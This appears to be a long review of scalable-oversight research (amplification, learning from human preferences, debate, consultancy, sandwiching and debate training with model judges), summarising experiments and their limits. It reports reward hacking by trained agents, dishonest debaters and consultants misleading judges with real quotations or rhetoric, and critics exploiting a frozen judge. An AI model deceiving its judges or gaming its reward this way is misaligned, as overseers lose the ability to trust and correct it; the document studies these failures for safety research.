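In the distance puzzle, the program could not work out the route itself. It compared the model's guess about the next point on the route with another candidate and kept whichever was better according to the model's own distance estimates. Amplification can therefore start from a rule that only improves on a guess, and rely on training to reach a solution.

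The learner was a small Transformer, the network design behind most language models. It started with random weights and used a vocabulary of roughly 10 to 30 symbols, so the experiment removed pretraining and natural language but kept the architecture. The experiment suggests that amplification doesn't always need pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about how amplification would work with a different network design.

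Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with, at worst, modestly more training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation because the model also had to answer the subquestions. But amplification needed far less supervision, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training. If a person had to split the questions, that difference would determine whether the method was affordable.

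Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break such tasks down at all. The puzzles were also convenient because the training questions covered every subquestion the program would generate. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to arrange this.

### Short lists of moves and well-informed judges

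The players in all these experiments chose from short lists of moves, such as a bright pixel, one of 44 measurements or one of 16 symbols. A player that moves at random still makes a legal move, and often an informative one, which helps explain how these systems could learn from scratch. Sukovic and Radanovic pointed out that in other fields it is hard even to define an argument. Most of the moves also could not be false, so the players had far fewer ways to mislead than a debater who can say anything.

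The judges had also learned from true labels or clinicians' decisions, and the program that split the puzzles was correct by design. Debate and amplification are meant for questions where nobody can supply such labels, decisions or programs. The experiments show that the protocols run on tree search, small image networks and a Transformer without pretraining, but the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the protocols would perform with open-ended statements and a judge who does not know the subject.

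### From Atari to language models

Ordinary reward modelling, in which a system learns from human preferences, has moved much further from its origins. Recursive reward modelling builds on it, but the ordinary version isn't a full oversight protocol because the person must be able to judge the output without help.

Earlier researchers had trained simpler systems on human ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. These choices train the reward model. If it assigns total rewards of R₁ and R₂ to the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

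e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, for example, that is about 73%.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but the agent in Qbert never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

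People had to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play. The resulting agent beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, though they found cases of reward hacking.

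Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to text. They kept the reward model and nearly the same formula, with people now choosing the best of four passages. The starting point was different. Instead of random weights, they began with GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They built the reward model from a language model too, since it had to understand what it was scoring. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward:

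R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, ρ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, π is the fine-tuned model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If fine-tuning makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty for that answer is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model's output close to text that the reward model scores reliably. In the writing-style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human raters had not been asked to check.

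With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's style to the original's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. People still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on one of the two datasets, but Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this showed real success. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they suspected that some raters were just checking for copied sentences because that was quick.

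A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed that when the penalty is too weak, optimising for the reward model's score improves summaries at first and then makes them worse, until higher scores go with summaries that people like less. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), after a round of supervised fine-tuning. People preferred the answers of their model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes the penalty as a usual part of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and proposes relaxing it where the original model's confidence was low.

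The method of learning from comparisons changed little when it moved from robots to text, but it came to rely on pretraining. For example, the penalty for moving away from the original model only makes sense if that model's behaviour is worth staying close to. The Atari agents had no such behaviour because they started with random weights, and a successor trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would be in the same position. Its developers could still keep collecting fresh comparisons as the system changed, which kept the 2017 agents learning the intended behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons also mattered for summaries, but made little difference to style.

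## Experiments with people as debaters, helpers and judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed studying debate with people in every role, because programs could not yet argue in ordinary language. Two people debate, one honest and one lying, and a third judges. Such an experiment needs no machine learning, and it tests whether the judge is good enough, which the theorems assume.

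Irving and Askell did not know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They thought of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It can lead judges to answers they could not reach alone if they drop mistaken beliefs once somebody exposes them, but if they reward statements that flatter a bias, debaters will learn to supply more such statements. If so, there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate favours the truth and below which it works against it. They called this only an intuition. They also suggested looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

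### Why results about people should last

"The algorithms may change; humans will not," Irving and Askell wrote. A judge who loses track of a long argument will do so whether a person, a language model or some later system wrote it. Irving and Askell expected knowledge about judges to transfer only in part. OpenAI's web page about the same proposal, *AI safety needs social scientists*, omitted that qualification and said that lessons from human debates "can be transferred to ML" (machine learning).

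The qualification matters because a verdict depends on the debaters' arguments as well as on the judge. Irving and Askell saw this in informal trials. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also win by asking both debaters to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might find it easy, so the honest debater's advantage could disappear if AI systems were the debaters.

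They also had computer scientists debate technical questions before a layperson. In one debate, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge sided with the liar. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Two debates prove little, but any debater, human or not, could lose in the same way if it can't tell what the judge has misunderstood.

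Failures in human experiments therefore carry over to AI systems better than successes. Honesty may win because people are poor liars, but if a person can fool the judge, a system trained to win could presumably learn the same trick. The clearest example is obfuscated arguments, which human debaters discovered. Irving and Askell also expected comparisons, such as between debate formats, to hold for longer than absolute success rates.

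Experiments with human debaters cannot test arguments that no human would make. A new kind of AI might persuade judges in ways that nobody has tried, and Irving and Askell conceded that generalising from human debaters to future systems is "a hard ask".

### Solving problems in small pieces

Amplification instead assumes that people can split a hard question into parts that others can answer without seeing the whole. The research non-profit Ought called this factored cognition and tested it with volunteers and paid participants.

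Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, so the groups finished only a few. In a separate trial, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles, leaving notes for whoever came next, and solved 4 of 40. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to attribute the failures to splitting the work. Ought provisionally concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

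In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the checking. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking is often easier and that developers could then use whatever system produces the best answers. This version of the idea is more promising if architectures change, because the model may reach its answer in any way, provided people can check the answer in small steps.

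In the new trials, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered rival answers, and one of them was trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave rival answers, and a different judge chose between them by the same procedure. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations. Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Twenty-two people worked on one question for more than two months, across 195 assignments, without reaching an answer. To make sure work on each question finished, Ought had the experts agree on a single branch of the argument and concede the rest, which is roughly how debate works.

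Ought (2020) then ran a smaller and better-measured trial on film reviews. One expert made a true or false claim about a review and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked weak, the whole claim was rejected. The trial produced 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance.

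With one way of combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, but Ought chose it after seeing the data. With another reasonable way, the method accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended on how Ought averaged their estimates.

In one debate, an expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting the reviewer's references to "rich kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, but the evidence was scattered and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters. Cutting up a text loses some of its meaning, and a better model answering the subquestions would not restore it. The extra hours are less of a worry, because a machine might do in seconds what took Ought's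 participants an afternoon.

### Non-experts with an unreliable helper

Once language models could hold a conversation, researchers could use a real model as the helper. Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model's knowledge of the task lies between that of non-experts, who have to supervise it, and experts, who mark the result. The non-experts succeed if they can use the model to reach the experts' answers without the experts' help, and have good reason to trust those answers. Experimenters can use sandwiching to test oversight protocols such as debate, amplification or plain conversation.

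Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried plain conversation. Participants answered questions with the help of an imperfect language model. In one task, the questions were about a story and the participants had a time limit. According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), they found effective ways to get trustworthy information from a model they could not trust, which made the experiment a first proof of concept for sandwiching.

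In their instructions to participants, Bowman and colleagues suggested asking the model for the best arguments on each side, asking it to criticise its own replies, and searching the story to check that quotations were real. They also warned that the model was very unlikely to contradict itself, so one mistake would affect all its later replies. They therefore advised participants to reset it several times and start again.

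Some of this advice would outlast language models better than the rest. People can check a quotation from any system that quotes. Resetting, like cross-examination, works only if people can clear the system's memory, and it addresses a habit that another kind of system might not have. Non-experts who had learned to handle one kind of helper would have to relearn some of those skills for another, even though the experiment did not change the helper's internals.

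### Debate with people who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues used AI debaters and human judges to test whether a debate can correct what people already believe. They chose ten technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, black hole images and "mirror" molecules, and wrote ten pairs of rival statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to prefer the false statement.

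The analysis covered judgements from 507 people, about half of whom began with the wrong general belief about their topic. Each person picked a statement, read one debate or consultancy, and picked again. In a debate, two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. In a consultancy, a single copy defended one statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

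| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
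| Read a debate, then discussed it with two language models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

Only the plain debate and the two kinds of vote produced statistically significant gains. Of the 92 judges in the plain debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, but final accuracy was still not far above chance. Among people who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement.

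The comparison with consultancy is less reliable than it looks. The consultancy judges started ten points higher than the debate judges, and the two groups' final scores differ by less than nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance with samples of 92 and 80 people. The direction in which judges changed their answers is better evidence. The consultant misled slightly more people than it corrected, while the debates corrected nearly five people for every one they misled.

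Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had judged the same debate alone, then combined their verdicts. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, reach the right majority about 65% of the time, so the improvement is about what we would expect from combining independent verdicts. Discussion did not make the groups of people more accurate. They were already right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and before they talked.

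### When models judge the same debates

Irving and Askell thought aligning a very capable system might take millions or tens of millions of short human interactions, spread over thousands of people. Human judgement is expensive, so it is tempting to use weaker language models as judges instead, as Kenton and colleagues did in training.

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight weaker language models and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of three or seven models did not reliably gain from the debates. In panels made up of copies of one model, members with a correct minority view gave it up during discussion more often than members with an incorrect one.

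After a debate, GPT-5.2 was a more accurate judge than people, right 90% of the time compared with 58%. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% when the assigned belief was false. A model that sticks to an assigned belief may just be following instructions, so this is a poor imitation of a person with a misconception.

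The human result also has limits. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, and each question was about a fact and required no long chain of reasoning. Because they did not train the debaters to win, the experiment measures how people respond to a language model that argues as instructed, whereas the case for debate depends on how people respond to one trained to persuade judges like them.

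### People remain open to influence

Practice might teach debaters to use manipulative rhetoric as well as to present evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that, among 369 participants, such rhetoric moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

This is compatible with the gains that Carro and colleagues measured, because a debate can correct more people than it misleads even if their verdicts depend partly on presentation. The tasks and judges were different, so one effect can't be subtracted from the other. If both debaters used the same rhetoric equally well, much of its effect might cancel out. But training on human verdicts would reward both debaters for learning it, and a debater with a weak case needs it more. Neither experiment included such training, so how much the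 problem would grow is unknown.

A change of architecture would not make human judges less susceptible to rhetoric, but it could change how quickly a system learns to exploit them. Language models learn from a great deal of human rhetoric in pretraining, whereas a system that had never read any would have to discover what works by trial and error. It might take longer to find the familiar methods, and it might also find some that no study has tested.

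Remedies on the human side, by contrast, require nothing of the model. Developers can train judges, combine their votes, or follow Irving and Askell in giving up on questions that people judge badly. They could also discard uncertain verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' data, judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Debaters could also learn to raise judges' confidence. Consultants in the same study raised their judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy slipped, and a filter for confident verdicts would have let many of those mistakes through.

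## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers studying debate in ordinary language mostly used QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories. Bowman (2023) explained in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that a story takes 20 to 45 minutes to read and that the questions require a grasp of the whole plot, so a quick keyword search does not help. For debates, experimenters choose questions that people usually got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time. They keep two of the four answers, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

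Each debater reads the story and defends one answer. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they choose to quote, much as the judge in the pixel experiment saw only a few pixels of the image.

These debates again rely on information asymmetry, using debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also tested debaters that were more capable than the judge, with GPT-4 debating and Claude 2, a weaker language model, judging. Debate did not improve the judge's answers to exam questions on general subjects, and the researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. A judge that lacks only the story can be as capable as the debaters, and it has to use what they say because it cannot answer the question from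 its own knowledge.

### What a verified quotation does

A debater could invent a quotation, and a judge without the text could not tell, so a program compares every quotation with the text. Khan and colleagues' version ignores punctuation and capital letters, and marks a quotation as verified only if the words match. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. Suppose the debate is about why a freighter captain in a story turns her ship around halfway to Mars. The right answer is that she wants to go back for a crew member she left behind, but one debater argues that the ship is short of fuel. If that debater invents a line in which the captain stares at an empty gauge, the program will not mark it as verified.

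The dishonest debater can still mislead the judge with a real quote. The captain tells her crew, "The tanks are nearly dry," and the program marks the quote as verified because those words are in the story. The honest debater then quotes the next sentence, "It was the first lie she had told them in nine years." The program checks only the wording, so the judge depends on the opposing debater for context. If the honest debater overlooks the second sentence, they will probably lose.

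Khan and colleagues say that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without that evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

### Human debaters, then language models

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story, in at most 500 characters and with up to three excerpts. The 194 judges could also look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

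The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and allowed them five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

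Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether and let the debates run longer. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Each judge received a score:

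score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who assigns the right answer 80% after continuing twice scores about −0.42, and one who assigns it 20% scores about −2.42. A judge who says 50–50 at the start, without continuing, scores −1. Over many questions, judges score best by reporting their true confidence.

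Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by ignoring the consultant and answering "50–50". In just over half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison is imperfect because the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, with a partly different group of people.

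When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at misleading judges. They were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

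Khan and colleagues got stronger arguments from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, by having it write 16 versions of each one. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive version. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw neither were right 60% of the time. A language model judge was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither. It reached 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

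Khan and colleagues' human judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Confident verdicts were less reliable in Carro and colleagues' debates about technology, where the judges had no verified source.

The more important result for debate as a training method came from a tournament of 20 debaters of different strengths. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped them more in defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. The tournament suggested that training debaters to win might also make the judge more accurate.

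Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, put that to the test. They took a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and first taught it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself before a language model that they had trained on human verdicts. At each of its turns the model wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and the judge's average final confidence in its side became each speech's reward, r₁ or r₂. Training moved the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

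1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target is about 67%. This reward is calculated without using the correct answer.

On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only to imitate. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Bowman had described a similar attempt at Anthropic in 2023, but Arnesen and colleagues write that earlier training had not significantly improved accuracy. Their trained debater quoted 96% more words than the imitator, while a model trained as a consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

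| Debaters | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Llama 3, during training (2024) | Language model | not tested | 68% | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues also investigated the source of debate's nine-point lead in the last row. They had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, then showed the judge both sides. Accuracy was 75%, so most of the lead came from hearing both sides. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. Refutation is central to the case for debate, but these debaters either did not refute each other usefully or did so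 without affecting the judge.

Khan and colleagues' experiments support this. They tried debates with only arguments, with only quotations, and with both. A language-model judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, because any free text helped the dishonest side. Of the 16 human judges who gave feedback, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had usually chosen poor quotations.

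### When the judge can read everything

If debate helps mainly because debaters find the right quotation, it should help much less when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. A text was hidden from the judge in three of the tasks, but nothing was hidden in the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

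Debate beat consultancy in both conditions, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy was a weak baseline, because they made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat. When the text was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain reliably, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse. Khan and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-4 in every role, where debate beat ordinary ways of prompting a single model on only one of ten benchmarks.

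On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it was given the text. Hiding a text therefore differs from the gap in ability it stands in for, because a judge who cannot follow a proof gains little from having it. Debates about a hidden story test whether two opponents can pick out the few sentences that matter. That is useful when nobody has time to read a large archive, but it is only one of the ways a future model might surpass its judge.

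On a logic task, by contrast, the judge had made a logical error of its own in 11 of the 12 mistaken verdicts that Kenton and colleagues read closely, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. A perfect quotation would not have helped correct these errors. Kenton and colleagues also doubted that people overseeing a far more capable system would have anything as convenient as a quotation checker.

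The length of the story also limits how long a debate can be. Bowman pointed out that if debaters keep quoting, the judge will eventually have the entire story and can ignore them and read it. The hardest cases in the theory, where the full argument is too long for anyone to read, cannot arise with a story that takes 45 minutes to read.

Work published in 2026 gives some evidence that debate also helps when no text is hidden from the judge. In 2024 the positive results had come mostly from hidden texts, so it was reasonable to suspect that debate helped little without them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found gains in three of five pairings of models on code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, although they too attribute part of the QuALITY gains to finding evidence. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model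 by debate on mathematics, without a hidden text, and got better results than by training with the judge alone. Carro and colleagues' human judges also improved without a hidden text. The QuALITY experiments are now best read as evidence about one part of debate, the competitive selection of evidence, which may be the easiest part to try on a different kind of AI.

### The same experiment with sensor records

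In a hypothetical debate, a refrigerated lorry's cargo has spoiled, and the judge has to decide whether the compressor failed or the driver left the door open. The debaters are systems trained on sensor data and never on text. They have ten days of readings from the thermometers, the door sensor and the compressor instead of a story. The judge sees only the short stretches of this record that the debaters reveal.

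The small networks in the sepsis experiment could not write an argument. Every language-model debater in the QuALITY experiments could write fluent prose before any debate training, and those debates would have made little sense without it. But prose may not be essential, since Khan and colleagues' judge did best with quotations alone. A system that only selects stretches of a record could take part, as the sepsis networks did by selecting single measurements. It would still have to understand the record well enough to select the right stretches, and that understanding is harder to replace than prose. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, could already follow a plot before it took part in debates. To find out how much such earlier training matters, an experimenter could pretrain one pair of debaters to predict sensor readings, start another pair from random weights, and give both pairs the same number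 of verdicts to learn from.

Developers had also trained the language models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that the models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. The researchers recommended QuALITY partly because a long story contains enough suggestive quotations for the dishonest debater to make a case. A successor without that training might lie more skilfully, so accuracy figures from the language-model debates could be too optimistic.

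Verified quotation would carry over easily in one respect, because a program can compare a reading and its time with the stored record as simply as it can compare words. It could even check a summary, such as the total time the door stood open, which a word-matching program cannot do for a plot. The judge would have more trouble, because most people would need a graph and some training to interpret a stretch of compressor current, while anyone who can read can understand a sentence from a story. Sensors can also be wrong, so a matching thermometer reading does not settle what the temperature was in the way that the text of a story settles what happens in it. It shows only what the thermometer recorded.

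Some knowledge cannot be quoted. A system that has learned from a million journeys might recognise a pattern that indicates a failing compressor, even if no single stretch of this record would convince the judge. Khan and colleagues raised the same problem for language models, whose learned knowledge often has no source to cite. They expected other fields to use other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and Bowman suggested scientific papers or code that the judge can run. For the lorry, a debater might ask for a simulation of the journey with the door closed. Each kind of evidence needs a checker that the judge has good reason to trust, and somebody has to build one for each field.

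The two fixed answers are the easiest part of the setup to reproduce, since any system that can argue either side can work with them. They also make the test less realistic, because someone has already written the right answer and one wrong one, whereas in actual use the model would have to propose the answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues came closer to actual use by studying debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions. Judges noticed this debater's mistakes much more often than those of a consultant with the same freedom, but they also rejected more of the debater's right answers. In the lorry experiment, one system could name any cause, and the other decided whether to object.

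Using real equipment instead of fiction would let the experimenter be surer of the right answer. Michael and colleagues judged that 13% of their mistaken debate verdicts involved a faulty question or answer, and which answer was right depended on what the question's writer had in mind. An experimenter can break a lorry's compressor on purpose and so know the cause of the fault.

Experiments with language-model judges may be flawed because the judge may already know the text. The stories are free to read online, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had trained on them. Debaters are supposed to know the story, but a judge that remembers the plot could answer without the debate. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% without help, no better than guessing, so it could not recall the answers from the questions alone. It might still have recognised a story after reading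 a few quotations from it, a possibility that a test on unpublished stories would rule out.

The problem is probably worse with factual texts. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models already knew many of the facts in BoolQ, a hidden-text task that uses questions about Wikipedia articles. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used a similar setup and reported mostly flat performance on BoolQ, unlike on QuALITY, as one might expect if the BoolQ debates added little. Newly recorded journeys would remove this kind of contamination, since no model could have trained on them. The judge would still need some background knowledge, and few people know as much about compressors as they do about the human motives in a story about a lying captain.

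The comparison groups would matter as much as the debaters. One group of judges should see random stretches of the record, and another should see stretches chosen by two systems that never respond to each other, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. A third group should get the entire record. If that group does best, the debaters have only saved the judge some searching. If that group still cannot find the cause, but judges given both the entire record and a debate can, the debaters are helping with something other than missing information.

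## Training with a language model as the judge

Most of the hidden-text experiments needed only enough verdicts to measure accuracy, but training needs far more than people can supply. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, generated 50 solutions to each of its test questions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 replies to each criticism. A small language model scored the 50,000 exchanges for each question at a cost of about three dollars.

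Length is another obstacle to human judging. An AI agent working on a long task can produce millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single attempt, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading. A computer program can score some attempts automatically, but it is better at checking that code passes its tests than at judging how easy the code will be to maintain, and it can't score a research plan. Kenton and colleagues give these reasons for using a language model as the judge. Google DeepMind, where they work, expects current models to supply the rewards for training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but would not judge individual outputs.

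If the next generation were a different kind of AI, the last language models would judge the first successors. Debate would then depend on having a language model as the judge, even if its rules didn't specify an architecture.

### Debate before a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every problem has one definite answer. They used the true answers to measure progress. They used them as a reward only in a separate run, which served as an approximate upper limit. They tested the models on problems held back from training.

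| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

In unrounded figures, debate raised peak accuracy from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in every 47 problems. True answers raised it to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap (2.11 ÷ 4.67), a share known as the performance gap recovered (PGR).

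Comparing the peaks understates the benefit of debate. Accuracy levelled off and stayed there with a critic, but without one it fell after its peak, and the reward did not indicate when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra two points. However, debate took more training steps to reach its peak, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

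When the judge read solutions without a critic, its verdicts became less reliable, although its weights never changed. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, its verdicts tracked the true answers for much longer. Showing the judge two rival solutions side by side did not help, and the model learned to exploit that arrangement even faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something counteracts this. If they are right, the problem will outlast language models, because it comes from the training and not from the kind of model being trained.

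The critic needed its own limits because it sees the solution before it speaks and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to write something that withstands any attack. With no word limit, the critic exploited the judge's weaknesses and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced, but a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because developers would keep only the solver's first response after training. However, both roles use the same weights, so habits the model learns as a critic could affect what it does as a solver.

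Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Training against this judge alone went wrong sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. This is weak evidence about a model with aims of its own, because an instruction is easy to unlearn.

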